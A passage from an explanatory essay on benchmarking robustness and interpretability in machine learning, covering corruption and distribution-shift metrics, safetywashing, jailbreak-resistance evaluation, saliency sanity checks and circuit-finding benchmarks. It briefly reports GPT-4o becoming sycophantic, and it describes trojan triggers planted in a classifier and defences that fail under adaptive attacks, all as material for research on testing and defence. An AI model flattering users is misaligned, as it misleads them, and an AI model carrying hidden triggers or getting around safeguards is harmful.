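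Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both papers, was also among the researchers who first proposed the size limit. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who proposed it intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. But by 2018 evaluation had proved very hard, and the best methods, which trained directly against the permitted changes, did not seem to resist other kinds.

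Two classifiers can swap ranks when the limit on the size of the permitted change is raised or lowered slightly. If classifier A scores 60% at 8 steps and 20% at 12, while B scores 55% and 35%, a leaderboard fixed at 8 steps ranks A first, though many users would prefer B. For this reason, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) recommends *robustness curves*, which plot the error rate against the limit and show where one classifier overtakes another. Of the 22 papers from leading conferences that it examined, 12 gave results for a single limit only.

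### Fog, noise and unfamiliar hospitals

Most changes to a classifier's input come from ordinary causes, such as camera blur, fog or a hospital's new scanner, rather than from an attacker. In these cases researchers want to know how accurate the classifier is on average. They can estimate that from a sample without searching for the worst case, so scoring is as easy as on ImageNet.

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. For each kind of corruption $c$, the metric divides the classifier's error by AlexNet's, so that hard corruptions do not dominate:

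$$\text{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$. The overall score is the average over the 15 kinds of corruption, and lower is better.

This score can improve without the classifier handling corruption any better. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clear photographs and 80% of foggy ones, while a newer network misclassifies 24% and 60%. The newer network's score for fog is 60/80, or 0.75, which looks like a solid gain. But fog raises AlexNet's error rate by 36.5 points and the newer network's by 36. The newer network is better in fog because it is better at recognising objects in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also proposed a relative version of the metric, which first subtracts the error on clear photographs. They found negligible improvement on this version between AlexNet and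 the much more accurate networks that followed it.

WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, has ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in practice. In one, a model must find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, and in another it must identify the species of animals photographed by cameras in new places. An ordinary held-out test is reliable partly because its training and test items come from the same source. WILDS gives up that condition for realism, so a good result at one new hospital does not guarantee a good result at the next.

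Ordinary accuracy also predicts much of a classifier's robustness score. Accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test set rose linearly with accuracy on the original. Miller, Taori and colleagues found similar patterns on many other datasets, including parts of WILDS, in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). When this pattern holds, testing a classifier under changed conditions adds little to what a researcher learns from the ordinary test.

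One measure of the new information is how far a classifier lies above the line, which Rohan Taori and colleagues called *effective robustness*. On the line for the rebuilt ImageNet, a classifier with 76% on the old test should get about 64.2% on the new one, and a classifier with 82% should get about 70.8%. Suppose the first gets 67% and the second 70.5%. The second is the better choice for someone who needs a classifier today. But the first lies 2.8 points above the line, so its developers may have found something that improves robustness itself, which a leaderboard that ranks classifiers by accuracy alone would not show.

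Miller and colleagues found that this pattern was much weaker for the tissue slides in WILDS and for some artificial corruptions. A separate test at an unfamiliar hospital is therefore worth running for medical images, because the ordinary score is a poor guide to the result.

Croce and colleagues checked whether classifiers that resist attacks also perform well under changed conditions. Among the classifiers they collected, those with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate on corrupted photographs and on photographs from other sources. This somewhat supports the hope that the toy problem would be useful elsewhere. However, the more robust classifiers were often more accurate on ordinary photographs too, so general accuracy may explain part of the benefit.

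### When a safety score measures general ability

The same suspicion applies to language models, whose general abilities have grown quickly. If a safety score rises whenever a developer trains a larger model, the developer can advertise ordinary progress as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to detect such scores.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics problems and medical questions. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores that captured as much as possible of the variation between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on a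 safety test, with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

where $m$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks (assuming no ties). If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

Ren and colleagues found that the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They counted anything below 40% as low. They also examined two popular measures of "alignment" with human preferences. MT-Bench, which has a language model grade answers to 80 conversational questions, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability, higher than the average among the ability tests themselves. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, the figure was 62.1%. The correlations with the amount of computing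 used in training were almost the same, at 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena.

The sample was small. If the Chatbot Arena figure is based on 26 independent models, its 95% interval runs from roughly 31% to 81%, which includes values that Ren and colleagues would call low. Many of the models also come from the same few families, so the real uncertainty is larger. The MT-Bench figure is more secure.

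If a safety score correlates highly with capability, it cannot distinguish work on safety from work on everything else, so funders should not use it to judge whether a safety programme is succeeding. The property it measures may still be important for safety, because a more capable model may really cause fewer accidents. A low correlation does not guarantee quality, since, as Ren and colleagues point out, a test that produced random numbers would have one too. A safety score may also measure things other than capability by accident. Desai and colleagues later found that test format predicts rankings better than the intended concept does.

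Image classifiers with nearly the same ordinary accuracy can differ widely in robust accuracy. RobustBench lists four that correctly classify between 93.68% and 93.79% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, but their robust accuracies are 73.71%, 63.89%, 64.20% and 0.26%. A developer therefore cannot reach the top of that leaderboard just by building a better ordinary classifier. Adversarial robustness is much harder to score than robustness to fog, but the score provides far more information beyond ordinary accuracy.

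### Resistance to misuse

Robustness is hardest to score when the test is whether a language model will refuse to help with harmful requests from someone trying to get around its safeguards. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that robustness research has become less rigorous as it has moved to such problems. In earlier work on images, the correct answer was known, and a limit on the size of the changes determined which ones were fair. A harmful answer has no formal definition, and there is no natural limit on what a user may type.

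Evaluators often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many such judges count anything except a refusal as harmful, even if the answer is useless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful answers that the judge misses. Evaluators must also measure the model's usefulness to guard against over-refusal, but usefulness depends on who is using the model. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second laboratory may not be able to repeat the first one's test.

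Fixed tests have made defences for language models look stronger than they were, as happened with images. Rando and colleagues cite several defences that gave much less protection in later tests adapted to them than in their original evaluations. They add that skilled people still find failures that automated tests miss. With images, programs could search for failures better than people, so AutoAttack could stand in for an expert most of the time, but nobody has an equally dependable substitute for testing language models.

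Some researchers reply that newer models are clearly harder to misuse than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of the average attempt but say protection against the most determined attacker has barely improved. They base this on other people's experiments and did not measure either trend themselves. The distinction still matters for policy, because a falling failure rate on a fixed list of requests is good news about casual misuse but weak evidence about an attacker who keeps trying new approaches.

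Rando and colleagues propose separating two aims. They say researchers who want to warn the public about a real weakness can demonstrate it without an exact metric, while those who want cumulative science should choose narrow problems with formal rules, such as the earlier limit on how much an attacker could change an image. Gilmer and colleagues had criticised such exact rules as unrealistic in 2018. Seven years later, Rando and colleagues complained that the problems had become realistic but lacked exact rules. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both the 2019 defence of the size limit and the later paper. A benchmark in this area has to give up some realism or some precision, and the better choice depends on whether its users want to compare methods or decide if a system is safe to release.

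### What carries over, and who does the attacking

The common task framework needs almost no change to test robustness when conditions shift but there is no attacker. A neutral scorer can hold back photographs from an unfamiliar hospital and compute each system's average score on them. The main addition is reporting each system's ordinary accuracy beside that score, so readers can see what the new test adds.

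Shared data, a written threat model, a rule that entrants hand over the system itself, and a public record of the results are parts of the common task framework that still work for robustness to attackers. Withheld test data matter less, because the CIFAR-10 test images have been public for years and memorising them had little to do with the scores that collapsed. Developers must not have access to the attack, and designing it after they have finished the defence ensures this. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to scoring an ordinary model on its test set, since in both cases the developers must not adjust the system afterwards.

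Defences are hard to compare because they may face attacks of unequal strength. In April 2026 MeanSparse, the defence in second place on RobustBench, had the highest score under AutoAttack, the test used on every entry, at 75.28%. An attack designed for MeanSparse had reduced its score to 73.10%, just below the leader's 73.71%. If someone put the same effort into attacking the leader, its score might fall too, and the order could reverse. New entries have a similar advantage over old ones that many people have already tried to break. The leaderboard addresses this by publishing both the AutoAttack score and the score under the best attack so far.

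Measuring robustness also requires people to attack the defences. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to test the claims it listed, and Croce and colleagues report that volunteers did not test them often enough to keep the site up to date. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes an event that included a separate contest for attackers. Every submitted attack was run against every submitted defence. Attacks were ranked by how often they succeeded, and defences by how many images they still classified correctly. This gave attackers a reason to take part, but the results covered only the attacks and defences that existed at the deadline.

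A new defence can make its own errors harder to find, so a sponsor who wants a common task for security has to keep paying skilled people to attack the entries, much as WMT keeps paying people to read translations. DARPA could pay for one speech recognition scoring program and use it for decades, because errors did not become harder to count as recognisers improved.

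## What an interpretability benchmark would have to score

An interpretability benchmark usually has no right answers to score against, whereas a robustness benchmark for images can use the original labels. A researcher who claims that a network recognises cats by their ears cannot look up the true reason, because the network's rules came from training and nobody wrote them. Outside judgement, which provided a check on translation metrics, is also harder to get. Readers of English can tell a good translation from a bad one, but nobody is that familiar with the inside of a network with a billion parameters.

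Researchers produce several kinds of explanation. A *saliency map* marks the parts of an input, usually an image, that mattered most to the output. In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers look for an algorithm inside the network and for the *circuit*, the group of components that carries it out. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks the first network's internal activity into many *features*, each ideally standing for one concept.

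### What the explanation is for

The position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods. About 59% had wanted to understand patterns in their data, the same share to increase trust, and 53% to debug a model (respondents could give several answers). Asked about difficulties, 44% said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was good.

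Part of the trouble is that each purpose needs its own score.

| Purpose | A score that fits it | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the model works | Agreement between the explanation and the model's internal steps | Whether anyone can follow the explanation |
| Predicting what the model will do | Share of new inputs on which someone with the explanation predicts the output | Whether the explanation gives the real reasons |
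| Debugging | Faults repaired, set against damage to other behaviour | Whether ordinary retraining would have done as well |
| Finding hidden faults | Share of deliberately planted faults found, and the number of false alarms | Whether real faults resemble the planted ones |

An explanation can do well on one row and badly on another. A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a small change to the input that would have reversed a decision. If it shows that a rejected loan applicant would have been approved if they were ten years younger, it may describe the model accurately but be useless to the applicant. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues contrast a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, with a developer, who needs to know what to fix.

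Anyone who has both the model and an input can run the model, so they don't need an explanation to predict its output. An explanation adds most when it helps predict what the model will do on inputs that nobody has thought to try. An ordinary test set has few of those, which makes prediction hard to score well, even though it looks like the easiest purpose to score.

### Two inputs that always agree

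Suppose a model estimates the risk of pneumonia from two yes-or-no inputs: whether a chest scan shows a shadow ($x_1$) and whether the scan came from a portable scanner ($x_2$). In one hospital's records the two inputs are always equal, because the staff happened to use the portable scanner for exactly the patients who had shadows. Here are three explanations of the model, with the output that each predicts.

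| Explanation | Neither present | Both present | Shadow, ordinary scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the shadow: $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The model uses the scanner: $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The model uses both equally: $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three explanations predict the model's output perfectly on the hospital's records, and a million more records from the same hospital would not distinguish between them. Suppose the model uses only the scanner. A doctor who believes the first explanation might install the model at a clinic with no portable scanners, where it would miss every case.

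The way out is to intervene, by giving the model the combination that never occurs in the records. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general scoring rule that makes the role of such interventions explicit:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(M),\, e(q))\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question about the model $M$, $q(M)$ is the true answer, $e(q)$ is the answer the explanation implies, and $D$ measures the error. The distribution $\mu$ determines how often each question comes up. If exactly one explanation has the lowest expected error, the problem is *identifiable*. If every question is about the hospital's records, all three explanations have an expected error of 0. If half the questions are instead about a shadow on an ordinary scanner, and $D$ is the absolute difference, the expected errors are 0.5, 0 and 0.25.

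The choice of questions therefore decides the winner, and a benchmark's designer has to make that choice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that a researcher could pick questions to suit a favourite explanation. It proposes requiring researchers to disclose their choice, so that readers can at least see it.

Interventions can be ambiguous too. Suppose a network computes the same signal twice, in components $h_1$ and $h_2$, and outputs the larger of the two. Deleting either one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the signal, but deleting both turns the output off. A score that credits a component only when deleting it alone changes the output gives neither any credit, while a score that credits any component able to do the job alone gives both full credit. Researchers have seen language models compensate for deleted parts in much the same way, and they call this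 the hydra effect.

### Thousands of mechanisms in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how common this is in networks that nobody designed to be ambiguous. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

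They applied two standard tests of a mechanistic explanation. The first runs a circuit on its own, without the rest of the network, and measures how often its output differs from the whole network's:

$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[S(x_i) = g(x_i)\big]$$

where $S$ is the circuit and $g$ is the network. The second, *interchange intervention accuracy*, starts from a proposed algorithm. The researcher replaces one of the algorithm's intermediate values with the value it would have had on a different input, makes the matching replacement inside the network, and checks whether the two outputs still agree. A score of 1 means that they always do.

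In this one network, 85 different circuits had zero error. Each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in an average of about 536 ways, which gives 45,543 explanations. Méloux and colleagues also started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. They tried just two, and both fitted, with 159 ways of locating them that scored perfectly. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

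XOR has only four possible inputs (plus some random noise, in these experiments), so there is little evidence to tell explanations apart. The problem might be milder in a network that has more to do. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four functions. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale needs to show it. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the ambiguity in their experiments either.

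If explanations are only for predicting or steering a model, having several good ones is no worse than having one. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently and predict the same results. But someone checking a model for a hidden fault needs to know what it will do in untested conditions, where explanations that agree on every test so far may make different predictions. A benchmark that marks answers against a single "correct" circuit could also fail a tool for finding another circuit that works just as well.

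### Explanations that look right

The oldest way to judge an explanation is to ask whether it makes sense to people, but an explanation can pass this test without reflecting how the network works. A saliency map that highlights the outline of a bird seems to explain well why a network answered "bird", yet an edge detector highlights the outline too, without using any information about the network.

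*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, including Moritz Hardt, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputing the maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as the learning disappears. Maps of the plain gradient and maps from a method called GradCAM did change. Those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, two popular refinements, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

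In a second test they shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them. The network did no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as though the digit's shape had informed the answer. Some other methods fell in between. Their maps looked much like the originals, but pixels counting for an answer were mixed up with pixels counting against it, which a person glancing at the picture could easily miss.

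*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticises these tests, showing that the result of randomising the weights depends on the images used. On images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided BackProp passed because it highlighted the relevant object in a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. A failure on ordinary photographs may therefore be partly due to the choice of images. However, the paper could not establish which maps were right, because it also had no correct map to compare them with.

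Automating the judgement does not remove the problem. Sparse autoencoders can produce tens of thousands of features, so researchers commonly have a language model describe each one, then score the description by how well a language model can use it to pick out the words that activate the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest ones.

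The random networks' features tended to respond to one or a few particular words, whereas a trained network's later layers had more abstract features. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is very easy to describe, so it scores highly. The score measures how easily someone can put a feature into words, which is worth knowing, but a network can score well without having learned anything.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made a great many comparisons without correcting for luck. The proposed safeguard for interpretability is to run the same method on $B$ randomised networks and count how many, $b$, score at least as well as the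 real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 99 random networks match the real score, $p$ is 4/100, or 0.04. Any interpretability benchmark could include this check with a modest amount of extra computation. A low $p$ only shows that the method found something a random network would rarely produce, so a wrong explanation can still pass.

### Deleting parts of a microchip

Testing an explanation by intervention is more demanding than asking whether it looks right. Such a test measures what is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from leading machine learning conferences, and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but the term did not mean the same thing in all of them. For saliency maps alone, researchers have randomised the weights, altered the highlighted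 pixels, or removed those pixels and retrained the network, and a method can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Even a sound intervention can lead to a bad explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could compare what the methods suggested with how the chip actually works.

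The researchers removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped some games but not others, because these transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that only some of the games needed at that point. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from this result that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of some transistors also followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.

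The deletion results were correct about cause and effect. They would also pass the stricter test of *specificity* that Orgad and colleagues recommend, which requires an intervention to change the target behaviour and leave unrelated behaviour alone. Removing a Donkey Kong transistor stops Donkey Kong and leaves the other two games running. The explanation would fail only when someone ran a fourth program that needed the same addition. A benchmark based on interventions should therefore hold back some interventions and some behaviours, as ImageNet's organisers held back labels.

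A games chip is very different from a brain or a neural network, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely. They studied only the start of three games, and isolating a single operation might have made the deletions more informative. But they knew that a good answer would describe a hierarchy, from transistors through logic gates and adders to the cycle of reading and executing instructions. Their methods found real patterns but did not come close to recovering that hierarchy.

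### Planted mechanisms and planted faults

Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists should test their methods on artificial systems with known answers. Interpretability researchers can do the same by building the answer into a network. *InterpBench* (2024) contains 86 small transformers trained to have known circuits, so a program can check which components a tool identifies correctly. If the planted circuit has 10 connections and a tool reports 12, of which 8 are correct, the tool has found 80% of the circuit, and 67% of the connections it reported are correct.

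Models with planted circuits are the closest thing interpretability has to a speech transcript, because the correct answer is known in advance. InterpBench predicts that a tool that fails on these models will also fail on leading language models. Success is much weaker evidence that a tool will work on leading models, since it might succeed only because the planted circuits are unusually tidy.

Researchers can score a tool's usefulness without knowing the model's whole mechanism. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults, or *trojans*, in an image classifier. They altered a small share of the training images or labels so that a particular trigger would produce a particular wrong answer. A smiley-face sticker made the classifier answer "bullfrog", and a fork anywhere in the picture could make it answer "cicada". They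 then showed people the output of various tools and measured how often it helped them identify the trigger.

This design has a ground truth and a practical purpose. The test set doesn't contain the trigger, so finding it is like finding a fault that ordinary testing has missed. But a trojan tends to be an especially strong association. The sticker worked on 95.8% of images, and a subtler accidental fault might be much harder to find. Casper and colleagues say the test is not a sufficient measure of a tool's value. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which describes a contest based on the test, calls it a basic sanity check because real faults are not all like trojans.

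### Would a scoreboard help?

Stephen Casper, who led the trojan study, is a prominent advocate of benchmarks in interpretability. The argument for them goes roughly like this:

1. Interpretability research has given engineers few tools that they use.
2. A large part of the reason is weak evaluation. Researchers judge explanations by intuition, or by a measure that each paper invents for itself.
3. In other parts of machine learning, shared benchmarks made goals concrete and exposed methods that did not work.
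4. Interpretability can have benchmarks too, provided they score help with engineering tasks.

The first step is partly true. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists cases where studying a network's internals led to better models, including an ImageNet classifier that set a record in 2013. About three-quarters of respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey had found explanations at least moderately helpful, though people who had not may have been less likely to respond. The evidence is weaker for safety, where Potts, who is optimistic about the field, could not point to a clear success. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, without needing to look inside the model as far as the public knows.

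There is good evidence that evaluation is weak. Of the 617 papers, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was meant to achieve, and 11% included a user study. The language model's answers agreed with the researchers' own on 88% of a small sample. It is harder to show that weak evaluation is why there are few useful tools. Large networks may just be very difficult to understand, and retraining a faulty model may often take less work than finding out what went wrong. The same gap between correlation and cause weakened Donoho's account of speech and vision.

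Opponents accept much of the history in the third step but draw the opposite lesson from it. They say that researchers in mainstream machine learning can work fast, use weak statistics and still arrive at something useful because a measure such as ImageNet accuracy filters out bad ideas. Interpretability, they argue, has no comparable measure of whether researchers understand a network's internals, so the same habits lead the field to spend years on findings that later turn out to be noise. They think interpretability should take its standards from older sciences such as physics, and that researchers should ask before publishing how they might be fooling themselves and what test would reveal it.

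The saliency maps that barely changed when the model's weights were randomised fit this diagnosis well. Neuroscience, which people sometimes suggest as another model, is an awkward one because its methods have also produced misleading findings. An fMRI analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons showed apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled a simulated chip's transistors one at a time and found some that only Donkey Kong needed to boot, even though those transistors perform basic operations that aren't specific to any game.

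The natural reply is to build networks whose mechanisms are known and see whether the tools recover them, as InterpBench does. The sceptics welcome such work but see a dilemma in it. Researchers who train a network realistically cannot be sure that it learned the algorithm they expected. They can know the answer by forcing the network to learn a particular algorithm, but it may then be unlike any network that people want to understand. Either way, researchers cannot trust that raising the score means improving the tools.

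This argument is a convincing warning against relying on one score, but a weaker objection to having benchmarks at all, since BLEU also needed human checks and was still useful. A tool that cannot find a planted circuit has a problem even if the circuit is unrealistic. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since one wants tests that weed out bad tools and the other objects mainly to treating a pass as proof that a tool works.

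### Definitions first, or actions first

Both position papers from 2026 hold that interpretability has enough methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues think it lacks definitions. They want researchers to say what they are explaining, to whom and for what purpose, and to make claims that an experiment could refute. They argue that deep learning could succeed with methods first and theory later because researchers could measure whether predictions improved, and that explainability has no such signal. If they are right, the fifth premise, that safety research is enough like speech and vision, fails for interpretability as researchers now practise it.

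They do not expect one universal benchmark to supply the signal. For each task, they would first measure whether explanations help people do it, then look for an automatic score that predicts the human result. WMT's contests for translation metrics similarly test automatic scores against human judgements. The automatic score would be practical for everyday use, but someone would have to keep running the human studies. A score that works for debugging image classifiers might also be uninformative for auditing a language model.

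Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. They object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another. A technique for steering a language model should also have to beat a well-written prompt or ordinary fine-tuning, which require no understanding of the model's internals. Such comparisons would give interpretability results that outsiders can check, which it has lacked.

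The obvious drawback of a benchmark of practical tasks is that research with no immediate use, including theory, would score nothing. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, has defended curiosity-driven work by arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that such work should continue and would not demand quick results from all of it. Potts adds that scientific theories matter in their own right, and that engineering fields eventually depend on them.

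A wrong explanation can also score well on a practical test. Suppose people find 30% of planted faults unaided and 55% with a tool's saliency maps, a gain of 25 points. If a third group finds 50% using maps that the same tool made from a network with random weights, most of that gain came from something other than what the network had learned, perhaps from having to look at each image more carefully.

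## What interpretability benchmarks have shown so far

Interpretability researchers have set up several common tasks since 2023. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents the one closest to Donoho's definition. It has two tracks. All entrants have access to the same training data and a public test set for trying out ideas. The organisers keep another test set private, and entrants upload their results to a leaderboard for scoring.

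### Finding a circuit

MIB's circuit track compares methods for finding the circuit that a language model uses for a task. The four tasks are working out who received something in a sentence, doing simple arithmetic, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

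A model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Every such sentence has a fixed partner with a different right answer, such as one in which Mary gives the apple. To test a circuit, the scorer runs the model on the original sentence but sets everything outside the circuit to the values it would have on the partner sentence. If the circuit does most of the work, the model should still prefer "Mary". *Faithfulness* expresses this as a ratio:

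$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the model's preference for the original answer over the partner's, measured with only the circuit $C$ intact, with the whole network $N$ intact, and with nothing intact ($\varnothing$). A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the network's preference exactly.

Larger circuits can reproduce more, so MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It then estimates two areas, where $k$ is the share of connections in the circuit $C_k$:

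$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A high circuit performance ratio (CPR) means a method finds parts that help the model give the right answer. A low circuit-model distance (CMD) means the method's circuits behave like the whole model, including any parts that work against the right answer.

CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. Suppose one method's faithfulness rises linearly to 1 at 20% of the connections and stays there. Its CPR is 0.90 and its CMD is 0.10. Another method's faithfulness rises linearly to 1.5 at 20% of the connections, because it leaves out the parts that hurt performance, then falls linearly to 1 when all the connections are included. Its CPR is 1.15, which is better, but its CMD is 0.28, which is worse.

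On the real models, random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7. The best method on average, a form of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, scored between 0.00 and 0.22. This method uses gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if a connection carried the partner sentence's signal. Information flow routes, which selects connections with similar signals at both ends and involves no intervention, did worse than random in three of 11 combinations of task and model. Methods that select whole components instead of connections also did badly, partly because the scoring counts all of a component's outgoing connections toward the circuit's size.

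MIB also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can directly check the connections a method finds. The method with the best average on the real models scored 0.71 on this test, where 0.5 is chance. A simpler variant that had done worse on ten of the 11 combinations scored 0.78. One planted circuit is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that the circuits that best reproduce a model's behaviour are also the most accurate.

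### Finding a variable

For the other track, Mueller and colleagues propose an algorithm that a model might be using, and compare competing methods for locating one of the algorithm's variables inside the model. When the task is adding two-digit numbers, for example, the variable is the carried 1. The scorer runs the model on 17 + 25, but replaces the activity that the method identified as holding the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the method has found the right place, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

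The table shows average scores across the layers of Gemma 2, a small Google model.

| What the method uses | Multiple-choice answer | Continent of a city | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for this variable | 95 | 75 | 31 |
| Selected neurons | 84 | 66 | 33 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 73 | 64 | 32 |
| Selected principal components | 57 | 63 | 32 |
| All the activity at one location | 61 | 48 | 29 |

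*Distributed alignment search* did best on most MIB tasks, which is unsurprising because it learns its directions by training on the quantity that MIB measures. The result for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is more informative, because researchers had hoped that SAE features would be more meaningful than individual neurons. When Mueller and colleagues used the same procedure to select neurons and SAE features, the SAE features did no better.

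Methods for finding the variable that represents the carried one in addition score close to chance on Gemma 2. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may not contain such a variable. A low score can therefore mean either that the method failed or that the model does not use the proposed algorithm. Speech recognition scores do not have this ambiguity, because there are always spoken words to recognise.

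### A contest with four teams

The BlackboxNLP workshop turned MIB into a contest in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports ten methods from four teams, compared with 36 teams in that year's WMT translation contest. Only one team entered the variable track, and many combinations of method, model and task have no score.

The entries improved on the earlier results. One team averaged the scores of several circuit-finding methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 on the names task, compared with 1.85 for the method that had the best average in the original tests. Another team resampled the training data and dropped connections whose effect changed from helpful to harmful between samples. Its CMD scores were excellent on most tasks, but its 0.45 for Llama on the colour questions was worse than an existing method's 0.09. Arad and colleagues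 conclude that there was no clear winner because the best method depended on the metric.

The gains in the variable track are harder to interpret. The team added non-linear steps to distributed alignment search, which raised its score in Llama from 75 to 84 for a city's continent and from 58 to 70 for its country. But Arad and colleagues cite work showing that a sufficiently flexible non-linear method can find almost any variable, even one the model does not have. The added steps may be computing the answer themselves. Testing on the private set cannot reveal this, because a method that computes the continent of one city can do the same for another.

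### Whether better reconstruction made better autoencoders

SAEs had their own hill to climb before MIB. An SAE converts a model's activity $x$ into feature values $h$, then tries to rebuild the activity as $\hat{x}$. In the basic design, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Most papers on new SAE designs measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed the activity for a given number of active features.

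These proxies can improve while the features get harder to understand. Every pig is a mammal, so a "mammal" feature should be active whenever a "pig" feature is. But an SAE can activate one fewer feature when the input is about pigs if it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead. Someone who mistook the second feature for "mammal" would then miss the pigs. Researchers call this *feature absorption*.

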